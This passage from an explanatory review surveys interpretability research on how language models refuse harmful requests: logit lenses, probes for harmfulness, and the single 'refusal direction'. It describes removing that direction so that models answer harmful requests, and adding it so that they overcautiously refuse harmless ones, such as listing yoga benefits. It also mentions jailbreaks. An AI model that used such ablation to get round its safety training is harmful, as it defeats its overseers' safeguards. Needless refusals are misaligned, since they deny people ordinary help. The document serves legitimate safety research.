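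Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a useful way to see what this leaves out. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the state at layer $l$, and let $\Delta^{(m)}$ be what layer $m$ adds to the residual stream. The model's actual scores for the next token are

$$W_U \,\mathrm{norm}\Big(x^{(l)} + \sum_{m \geq l} \Delta^{(m)}\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector and $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

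$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(x^{(l)}\big) = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}\big(x^{(l)}\big)$$

In GPT-2 the results often make sense. nostalgebraist found that the middle layers predicted "enormous" or "massive" as the word after "an" in a sentence that describes GPT-3 as "an autoregressive language model". Early layers tended to produce nonsense or crude predictions, which later layers refined.

Zhou and colleagues applied the lens to the last token of each prompt. In the chat version of Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, recognisable words appeared from about layer 16 to layer 24. They included "sorry", "unsafe" and "not" for harmful requests, and "glad" and "good" for harmless ones. The base version gave much the same words for both kinds of request, such as "answer" or the Italian or German "quelle".

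The researchers' appendix explains that "emotion" refers only to whether the model is accepting or rejecting the request. The list of 23 negative tokens includes "sorry", "cannot", "refuse", "refused", "unable" and the beginning of "apologize". The positive list includes "Sure", "steps" and the number 1, which often opens a list of instructions. Most of these tokens are words that begin refusals or answers, so a middle layer that decodes to "sorry" holds an early guess at the reply, and we don't need to suppose that an emotion comes before it. Nostalgebraist also saw rough guesses give way to better ones in GPT-2, which had no safety training, on ordinary text.

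The comparison with base models is more interesting because it suggests that safety training put the refusal words there, but it has a weakness in the prompts. Zhou and colleagues ended the base model's prompts with a line break to imitate the chat format. A question followed by a line break could come from a school worksheet, where "answer" is a sensible next word. Earlier tests on Pythia showed that a base model refuses much more often when the prompt describes a polite assistant, so a fairer comparison would have given the base and chat versions the same dialogue.

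### How the lens distorts

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose that in the final layer the direction for "sorry" is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "answer" is $(0, 1)$. If a middle layer stores a coming apology along $(0, 1)$ and a later layer rotates it to $(1, 0)$, the lens will decode the middle layer as "answer", even though the model still outputs "sorry". nostalgebraist pointed out this possibility in the original post. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that only the last layers must align with $W_U$, and each earlier layer can use whatever direction suits the next computation.

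Belrose and colleagues found that the problem is common. The lens gave poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, three families of open models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top guess was often the token the model had just read. Even when the guesses looked plausible, the lens favoured some words over others regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers, measured as the divergence between the lens's average word probabilities and the model's. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different size diverged by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

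A model can also have the information it needs to produce a word that the lens doesn't show. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first only in the last few layers, so the earlier layers must have carried the necessary information in some other form. Conversely, a word can appear in the lens without reaching the output. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Both errors matter for the three-stage account, which treats the absence of refusal words in early layers as a sign that no reaction has formed, and their presence in middle layers as a step towards the reply.

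Researchers have since built better lenses. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens first passes the state through a correction learned for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}\big(x^{(l)}\big) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(A_l x^{(l)} + b_l\big)$$

Training chooses the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. This removes most of the bias, but the correction can use anything that correlates with the final output, so it tends to produce the answer before the model has computed it. If requests containing "bomb" usually end in a refusal, a tuned lens could decode "sorry" from a layer that encodes only the presence of the word "bomb".

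One result from the same work does support Zhou and colleagues. Belrose and colleagues trained corrections on the base model LLaMA 13B and used them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. On a set of assistant conversations, these corrections worked about as well as corrections trained on Vicuna. Chat training apparently changes the coordinates little. If this also holds for Llama-2, the different words that Zhou and colleagues decoded from base and chat models probably reflect differences in what the hidden states contain.

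The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), measures how a small change in a middle-layer state would alter the model's current and later outputs, averaged over a thousand texts. It multiplies the state by this average effect before converting it into words. The researchers applied the lens to a model before and after post-training and found evidence for something like the second stage. Concepts such as safety concerns appeared in the middle layers only after post-training, and they appeared while the model was still processing the user's message, earlier than the position that Zhou and colleagues examined. An invited review, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, reproduced the core claims about the lens on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B but predicts that it will miss some concepts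 and produce many false positives. Even this lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, so it cannot test the claim about early recognition of harm.

### Measuring agreement between guesses

Zhou and colleagues wanted a number for how regularly the middle layers produce the same words. They call it Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each prompt, take the $k$ highest-scoring tokens from the logit lens at layer $l$. Count how many prompts each token appears for, and call the $k$ largest counts $n_1, \dots, n_k$. With $N$ prompts, the consistency is

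$$C_l = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k}{k\,N}$$

Suppose we take the top two guesses for four harmful prompts:

| Prompt | Top two guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | sorry, not |
| 2 | sorry, cannot |
| 3 | sorry, not |
| 4 | unsafe, not |

"Sorry" and "not" each appear for three of the four prompts, more than any other token, so

$$C_l = \frac{3 + 3}{2 \times 4} = 0.75$$

The score does not depend on what the words mean, so four prompts that all decoded to "answer" and "quelle" would score a perfect 1. In the example, "cannot" and "unsafe" lower the score although they suggest refusal as much as "sorry" does. The score would also rise, for reasons unrelated to safety, if the lens tended to produce certain words regardless of the text.

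Zhou and colleagues set $k$ to 5 and averaged the score over eight middle layers for each of seven chat models. They compared this average with how often each model fulfilled harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as fulfilling the request.

| Model | Mean consistency | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.66 | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.81 | 0.0% |
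| Llama-3 8B | 0.54 | 0.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.25 | 11.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.36 | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.41 | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.48 | 7.3% |

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.516 between consistency and the share of harmful requests answered. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, the correlation was −0.810. They conclude that models with more consistent middle layers are safer.

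Seven models can support very little of this. To test whether a correlation $r$ from $n$ models differs from zero, we can compute

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

which gives −1.35 for the first correlation and −3.09 for the second. With five degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-values are about 0.24 and 0.03. If there were no relationship at all, a correlation at least as strong as the first would turn up in about one set of seven models in four. The second passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.15, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or quite weak.

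The printed figures also give slightly different correlations, about −0.46 and −0.80. The first depends heavily on Mistral v0.1. Without that model it strengthens to −0.84, which would fit the study's conclusion better but shows how unstable an estimate from seven points is. The calculation also treats the seven models as independent, but they come from only three families of base model. Both Vicuna models started from Llama-2, and Mistral v0.2 is a further-trained v0.1.

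Even a reliable correlation would not establish the mechanism. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request, and begins most refusals the same way, will tend to have similar states shortly before it starts writing the refusal. Thorough safety training could produce both the uniform states and the refusals. A more informative test would compare equally severe requests within one model, to see whether the ones it answers are those with weaker refusal words in the middle layers.

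### Swapping one state for another

The last piece of evidence comes from a form of activation patching. While a model processed a harmful prompt, Zhou and colleagues replaced one of its middle-layer states with a whole state from harmless prompts. If refusal depends on a negative reaction in the original state, the model should become more likely to answer. After the replacement, the two Llama-2 models answered under 2% of harmful prompts, while other models answered far more.

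Where the effect is large, it shows that the replaced state influences whether the model refuses. It does not show which part of the state is responsible. A hidden state holds everything that the model passes on at that position, including the topic of the request, its format, any signal of harm and the draft of the first reply word. Write the difference between the harmless and the harmful state as a sum:

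$$x_{\text{harmless}} - x_{\text{harmful}} = e + h + w + \dots$$

where $e$ is the difference in "emotion", $h$ the difference in perceived harm and $w$ the difference in the planned first word. The swap adds the whole sum at once. Any one of the terms could change the reply by itself, and "emotion" might contribute nothing. It is like replacing every document in a patient's file and concluding, when the doctor changes the prescription, that the blood test must have been the reason.

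Two other swaps could narrow this down. Swapping in a state from a different harmful prompt would change the topic but keep the signal of harm and the planned refusal, so the model should still refuse. Swapping in a state from a harmless prompt that the model refuses would separate detecting harm from reacting to it. Zhou and colleagues report neither comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the general point that showing an intervention changes a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying the behaviour's mechanism.

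The Llama-2 results fit the account least well. These two models had the highest consistency of the seven, so by the paper's own measure their second stage is the clearest. Yet replacing the state where that stage is supposed to occur hardly affected them. Zhou and colleagues observe in another context that refusal words can regain their lead in the later layers. This may have happened here, since only one state had changed and the later layers could still draw on the original request through attention to earlier tokens. If so, the middle-layer state at the last token is one route to refusal in these models, but not a necessary one.

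### Which stages hold up

The evidence for the three stages is not equally strong. For the first, Zhou and colleagues showed that classifiers can identify a prompt's source from early layers and can distinguish harmful benchmark prompts from harmless ones written by chatbots. Harmfulness itself may also be decodable there, but these data cannot separate it from vocabulary and style. The researchers did not intervene on early layers, so the study gives no evidence that the model uses the information the classifiers detected. Later researchers tested more directly whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

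The second stage has somewhat better support. Words associated with refusal can be decoded from the middle layers of several chat models, though the lens introduces distortions. In some models, refusal can also be controlled through a middle-layer state, but it is unknown why. No experiment in the study shows that "emotion" plays a causal role, and the word lists make it doubtful that a separate emotional step exists.

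The third stage is the safest and least surprising claim, because the last layer's state determines the next token by construction. When a model is about to write "I cannot", its final state has to favour "I". The claim that refusal wording builds up over the late layers is more substantial, and newer evidence from a different method supports it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Gemma-2 9B's chat version into components and looked at the features most associated with one of them. At layer 9 these mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At layer 31 of 42 they concerned apologies and safety warnings. Ablating the component at layer 31 reduced explicit refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of replies were softer deflections, and only 10% were neither.

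In this one model, the late layers therefore help control both whether it refuses and how it phrases a refusal. The features at layer 9 also fit only part of the older account, because they describe content (step-by-step guides and chemical reactions) that a school chemistry lesson would also contain.

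## When does a classifier trained on hidden states say something about the model?

The classifiers in the three-stage study scored above 95% on prompts they had not seen, but they could have done so by recognising who wrote each prompt. High accuracy alone is therefore not enough to show that a model represents harm. Several controls can rule out other explanations for a classifier's accuracy, but most studies use only one or two.

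### Accuracy on training prompts and on new ones

A linear probe labels a hidden state $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each state, training can adjust 4,097 values, the 4,096 in $w$ plus $b$. Suppose we have $n$ prompts and give each a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. To fit them all, it is enough to solve

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

This is a system of $n$ linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If $n$ is at most 4,097 and the points are in general position, meaning with no accidental alignments, the system has a solution for every set of labels. In a plane, the limit is three points. A straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two, but no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

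A probe trained on 1,000 prompts can fit them perfectly whatever their labels, so only its accuracy on held-out prompts counts. Even that accuracy may come from topic, wording, length or anything else that differs between the two classes of prompts.

A tiny difference between datasets can be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, usually don't. A rule that checks only the final character would separate the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier on a model's internal features that identified which of 18 datasets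 a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those, knowing the dataset was enough to know the label.

### Random labels and selectivity

A powerful probe may also learn a task by itself, using the hidden states only to look up which word it is reading. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes on the states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo has no reason to represent these random tags. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

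$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the neural network learned an arbitrary list of tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

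The method needs some adapting for whole prompts. A probe can memorise a word's random tag and reuse it when the word recurs in the test data, but it can't do this for a new prompt with its own random label. The labels therefore have to be assigned to something that recurs across prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives one random label to all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from position alone. A similar control for harm could give each topic a random label, so that all prompts about chemistry count as "harmful" and all prompts about banking as "harmless". If a probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones could come from memorising topics.

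Researchers disagree about how much control tasks show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they imitate language tasks poorly, because the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that was the least selective when measured with control tasks and the most selective by another measure.

For studies of refusal, the bigger limitation of selectivity is that it measures the probe's capacity and does not reveal flaws in the data. A probe that detected only AdvBench's full stops would score nearly 100% on harm and 50% on random labels, a selectivity of about 50 points, without any information about harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

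### Text baselines and matched prompts

If a classifier that sees only the text of the prompts does as well as a probe trained on hidden states, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the words in the prompt. The comparison usually uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

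*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes on hidden states with classifiers that see only the text. It uses XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). The best text classifier scored 0.728, and probes on four base models scored 0.878 to 0.931. These models' hidden states therefore carry information about harm that word counts miss. The probes' lead was smaller on OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts.

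Even when a probe clearly outperforms a text baseline, the reason could simply be that the language model represents synonyms similarly. Tsatsos's text classifier learned from only 450 prompts and had no information about words outside them, whereas a language model represents "explosive" much like "bomb".

Matched pairs are a harder test because the two prompts share a topic and form but differ in what they ask for. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, then tested them on such pairs, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it. AUROC was at least 0.996 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

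The probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 83–93% of pairs, but they had mostly learned to recognise dangerous subjects, so no single threshold worked well. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about fraud score 6 and 5. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about fraud also blocks the harmless one about malware. The AUROC in this example is 0.75, because the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request. In one of Schwarz's models, a version of Llama modified to refuse less, the original threshold blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

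### How probes fail on new datasets

The best-known test on new datasets, by Wang and colleagues, covers seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, including the Llama model discussed in the previous section. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was 98.8% to 100% on held-out prompts from the same sources, 79% to 95% on Dolly, an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts, and 0% to 43% on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. These last two sets contain no harmless prompts, so 0% means that the probe classified every request as harmless.

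To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained new probes on datasets such as AdvBench and had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts in two steps. First it replaced the dangerous words but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Then it paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their structure too. The correct label for both versions is "harmless".

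| Model | Original AdvBench prompts | Harmless words, same form | Harmless words, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe flagged nearly 80% of the harmless prompts that kept the original form but only 4% of the paraphrases. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instructional phrasing and trigger words. Their evidence for trigger words is that probes falsely flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

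This is good evidence about these particular probes. The substitutions were sometimes odd because GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-sounding words, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for "launder money". Paraphrasing may have removed this oddness along with the form, but even then the probes would have been responding to something other than harm.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the problem is inherent to probing, but their results don't establish this. Their probes never saw harmless prompts in the same form as the harmful ones, so nothing in training discouraged the shortcut. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes recovered the distinction in all three models tested. Kale and Vishwanath found something similar in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), which studies probes that look for malicious instructions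 hidden in the text an AI agent reads. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data cut the false alarm rate on such look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%.

Part of the collapse may also come from the threshold. Accuracy depends on where the probe draws the line between harmful and harmless, and scores can shift between datasets even when their order stays largely right. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and the reported losses in it are smaller. Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained probes on the rest, and tested them on the one held out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

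### A claim of 99% accuracy

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues report that small classifiers trained on hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy. They trained a probe on each layer and combined several layers into one detector.

The choice of datasets explains most of the contrast with Wang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' harmful training examples were 1,000 descriptions of explicit images, and their harmless ones were 1,000 generated sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. Accuracy was 88% to 99.5% on the three test sets that also consisted largely of prompts for image generators.

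A fourth test set, drawn partly from tweets, was less like the training data. All six models scored about 84% on it. The reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of its texts were harmful, so a detector that always answered "harmful" would have scored the same. They also imply that the detectors flagged 91–100% of the harmless texts. At a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught only 5–26% of the harmful texts.

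Wang and colleagues' probes classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, while these detectors classified nearly every unfamiliar text as harmful. Both errors make sense if a probe learns to tell apart the two sources its training examples came from. If all the harmless examples describe cosy homes, the probe may classify a tweet about football as harmful because it isn't about a home. The detector reached 97.0% on multi-turn conversations without further training, which a detector that flagged everything could not do on a balanced set. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different datasets, so this test also can't show whether the detector recognised harm or the source of the text.

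*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. It concludes that safety information is "organized in linearly separable form", but its probes have 12.6 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as a linear probe on the same states. Supporting that conclusion would require a linear probe and a selectivity test.

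The strongest positive result comes from probes that predict what the model will do. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last prompt token to predict whether the reply would be unsafe, without splitting related requests between the training and test sets. For Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC was 0.983. It was still 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where detecting harm in the request would help little. In one example, the model refused to write a graphic description of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave the request a high score (0.998), and the probe for unsafe replies correctly gave it a low one (0.069). In three other models the AUROC for unsafe replies was 0.889 to 0.938.

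### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe may pass all these tests and still detect something that doesn't affect refusal. Comparing models that behave differently can reveal this. Tsatsos trained probes on base models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. On XSTest the AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, so most of what these probes detect was present before safety training. Llorente-Saguer compared chat models with versions that others had altered to stop refusing, and the AUROC for harmful requests differed by at most 0.003. As with the base models in the previous section, a signal that probes can detect this well in models that don't refuse cannot be enough to cause refusal.

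A more direct test is to erase the property and see whether behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with parts of speech in BERT, a model that predicts missing words. If $w$ is a probe's direction, scaled to length one, we can remove what the probe reads by subtracting the state's component along it:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

The old probe now gives every state the same score, because $w \cdot x' = 0$. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the model's predictions stay the same, the model was probably not using the information the probes read. The study found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words.

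For refusal, the equivalent experiment would erase harmfulness from the hidden states and count refusals. Removing many directions damages a hidden state regardless of what they represent, so a fair comparison also removes the same number of random directions. Erasure can also miss copies of the information. In Llorente-Saguer's study, the directions found at the last template token and across the words of the request were 73 degrees apart, and removing the first barely affected detection from the words. If a model still refused after such an erasure, it might have used information about harm from another position. Later sections cover activation patching and mediation tests, which allow a closer look at where the model gets this information.

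### Detectors and explanations

A probe used as a detector only has to predict well on the inputs it will be used on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes Google DeepMind uses to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Gemini has already computed the hidden states, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify the prompt. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further. The main difficulty was again unfamiliar data. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design, and probes needed varied training data to perform well more generally.

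A probe can be a useful detector of harmful prompts even if we don't know what information it uses, just as a hall thermometer can help detect a broken boiler. But a detector also needs a low false-alarm rate, and methods with similar AUROCs can perform differently when false alarms are kept low. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of fitting a direction, with average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the second caught 70.6%.

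An explanation of refusal has to show that the probe detects harm itself and that the model uses this information when it refuses. A probe that scored 85% on matched pairs, and whose direction the model was shown to rely on, would explain more than one that scored 99% on AdvBench and Alpaca. Liu and colleagues say in their methods that they don't claim the model uses these features to generate its replies. But they also conclude that models recognise harm and fail to act on it, which holds only if the probes detect harm itself.

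### What a failed probe shows

A probe's failure on new prompts doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues' models judged nearly all the requests correctly when asked, so they contained information about harm that the probes had missed.

Asking a model whether a request is harmful also changes its hidden states. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that telling a model to classify its input makes malicious and harmless inputs easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels it must choose between are meaningless. A model may therefore be able to judge harm when asked, but not do so when it simply answers a request. Good answers to a direct question show that the model can work out whether a request is harmful, but not that it does this before refusing.

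A probe can also fail because it uses the wrong hidden states. When Liu and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens instead of using only the last token's state, accuracy on one benchmark fell by about 60 percentage points, to 33%. A linear probe will also miss information that a layer stores in a non-linear form.

Retraining a probe can show whether its training data caused it to fail, but it doesn't always improve the results. Li and colleagues' probes for harmful requests did little better than guessing when the requests mixed languages, and training on ten languages barely changed their average performance. Failure after suitable training is more informative than failure on the first unfamiliar dataset, but it applies only to the layer, token position and type of probe that the researchers tested.

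## What does the single refusal direction show?

A probe reads hidden states without changing them, so its accuracy can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. Arditi and colleagues changed the hidden states of 13 open chat models. In each model, they found a single vector that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added to the hidden states and answer harmful ones when removed. In much of the later research on how models refuse, researchers build on this result or dispute it.

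"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" concluded that the direction is "necessary and sufficient" for refusal. Experiments on newer models have mostly reproduced the effects, but both words need qualifying.

### One vector from 256 prompts

The 13 models belong to five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They recorded the hidden states at the post-instruction tokens, the fixed template tokens that follow the request. For every layer $l$ and every such position $i$, they averaged the states over each set of prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

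$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(q)$$

The difference-in-means vector $r$ is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were $(4, 5)$ for harmful prompts and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. Then $r = (3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, the refusal direction.

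Averaging over 128 prompts makes the random variation about 11 times smaller than in a single state. But any systematic difference between the two sets of prompts remains, including differences unrelated to harm. If the first number in the example measured harm and the second reflected only punctuation, punctuation would contribute more to $r$ than harm would.

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which makes 160 possible vectors. For each model, the researchers tested the possible vectors on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most. Adding the vector also had to induce refusals, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They excluded the last layers, where a vector might only make particular words of the reply more likely.

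### Adding the vector and projecting it out

Activation addition adds the chosen vector to the hidden states of one layer, at every token position:

$$x_i^{(l)\prime} = x_i^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

In the example, a harmless prompt's state moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(4, 4)$. The vector keeps its original length, so the shift is as large as the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

Directional ablation removes the part of a state that lies along the direction, with the same projection that erases what a probe reads:

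$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

For the state $(5, 5)$, the dot product with $\hat{r}$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. Subtracting $7\hat{r} = (4.2,\ 5.6)$ leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$.

| State | Component along $\hat{r}$ |
|---|---|
| Average harmful prompt, (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Average harmless prompt, (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless prompt before addition, (1, 0) | 0.6 |
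| The same prompt after addition, (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Harmful prompt before ablation, (5, 5) | 7 |
| The same prompt after ablation, (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Addition moves the harmless prompt's component most of the way to the harmful average. Ablation sets the harmful prompt's component to zero, which is below the harmless average in this example. In the real models, most harmless prompts have a component close to zero, so ablation gives a harmful prompt roughly the value a harmless one would have.

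The two operations test the hypothesis that refusal depends on the component along one direction. Ablation would have little effect if the model could refuse in other ways, and addition would have little effect if a refusal also required a dangerous topic.

### What happened to the replies

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Refusals fell steeply in all 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. A separate model that checks for harmful content also flagged more replies after ablation, which showed that more than the wording had changed.

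In a test on 100 harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset, adding the refusal direction to the models' activations made them refuse requests they normally answer. One model declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. In an early run of the experiment, Gemma 7B refused to name five books about machine learning, on the grounds that people can use machine learning maliciously.

The effect of adding the refusal direction is easy to reproduce. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha computed difference-in-means vectors for three newer models. With these vectors added, Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmless requests, Qwen 3 8B refused 98 and Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.

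### Necessary for which refusals?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, interprets such experiments cautiously: ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the prompts tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context.

There is good evidence that the direction is necessary for refusing harmful requests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that calling a component necessary means claiming that a specific request would have received a different reply without it. An average shift in a model's outputs can't establish that, but the Llama-3 8B result comes close. The model refused 95 of the 100 requests before ablation and one afterwards, so at least 94 individual refusals disappeared.

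The direction is not necessary for every kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) also studied models instructed to refuse everything. Under this instruction, Qwen2.5-3B declines to compare nuclear fission with nuclear fusion. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers computed directions from harmful and harmless prompts, much as in the 2024 study. Ablating one such direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, but the models mostly kept refusing when instructed to refuse everything.

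Wang, Miehling and colleagues then looked for directions that control these instructed refusals. They had a model write refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions, kept 200 pairs, and extracted up to five directions from the differences in hidden states. Ablating all five did not stop Llama from refusing. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but made many replies incoherent, which the researchers do not count as success. They conclude that instructed refusal has a more complex geometry than refusal of harmful requests.

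That conclusion may be premature, because the directions for harmful requests were extracted at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied, while those for instructed refusals were extracted at the end of a complete reply. The model's state at that later point may reflect that it has declined without containing whatever caused it to decline. This objection doesn't affect the earlier finding that instructed refusals persist after the direction for harmful requests is ablated.

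### What sufficiency leaves out

If adding one vector makes a model refuse to discuss yoga, that vector is sufficient to cause refusal in that context. This doesn't show that harmful requests normally cause refusals in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that adding a direction may bypass the earlier computation that would normally produce it. The altered states may also be unlike any that occur naturally, since an ordinary prompt about yoga never produces a full-strength refusal signal at every word.

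Even a component that passes both tests, necessity and sufficiency, may explain little. In the house with central heating, the wire from the thermostat to the boiler passes both. Cutting the wire keeps the heating off, and putting a current through it turns the heating on however warm the house is. But the wire doesn't measure the temperature, so someone who knew only about the wire couldn't predict when the heating would start. The refusal direction could similarly carry a signal whose content the model works out elsewhere.

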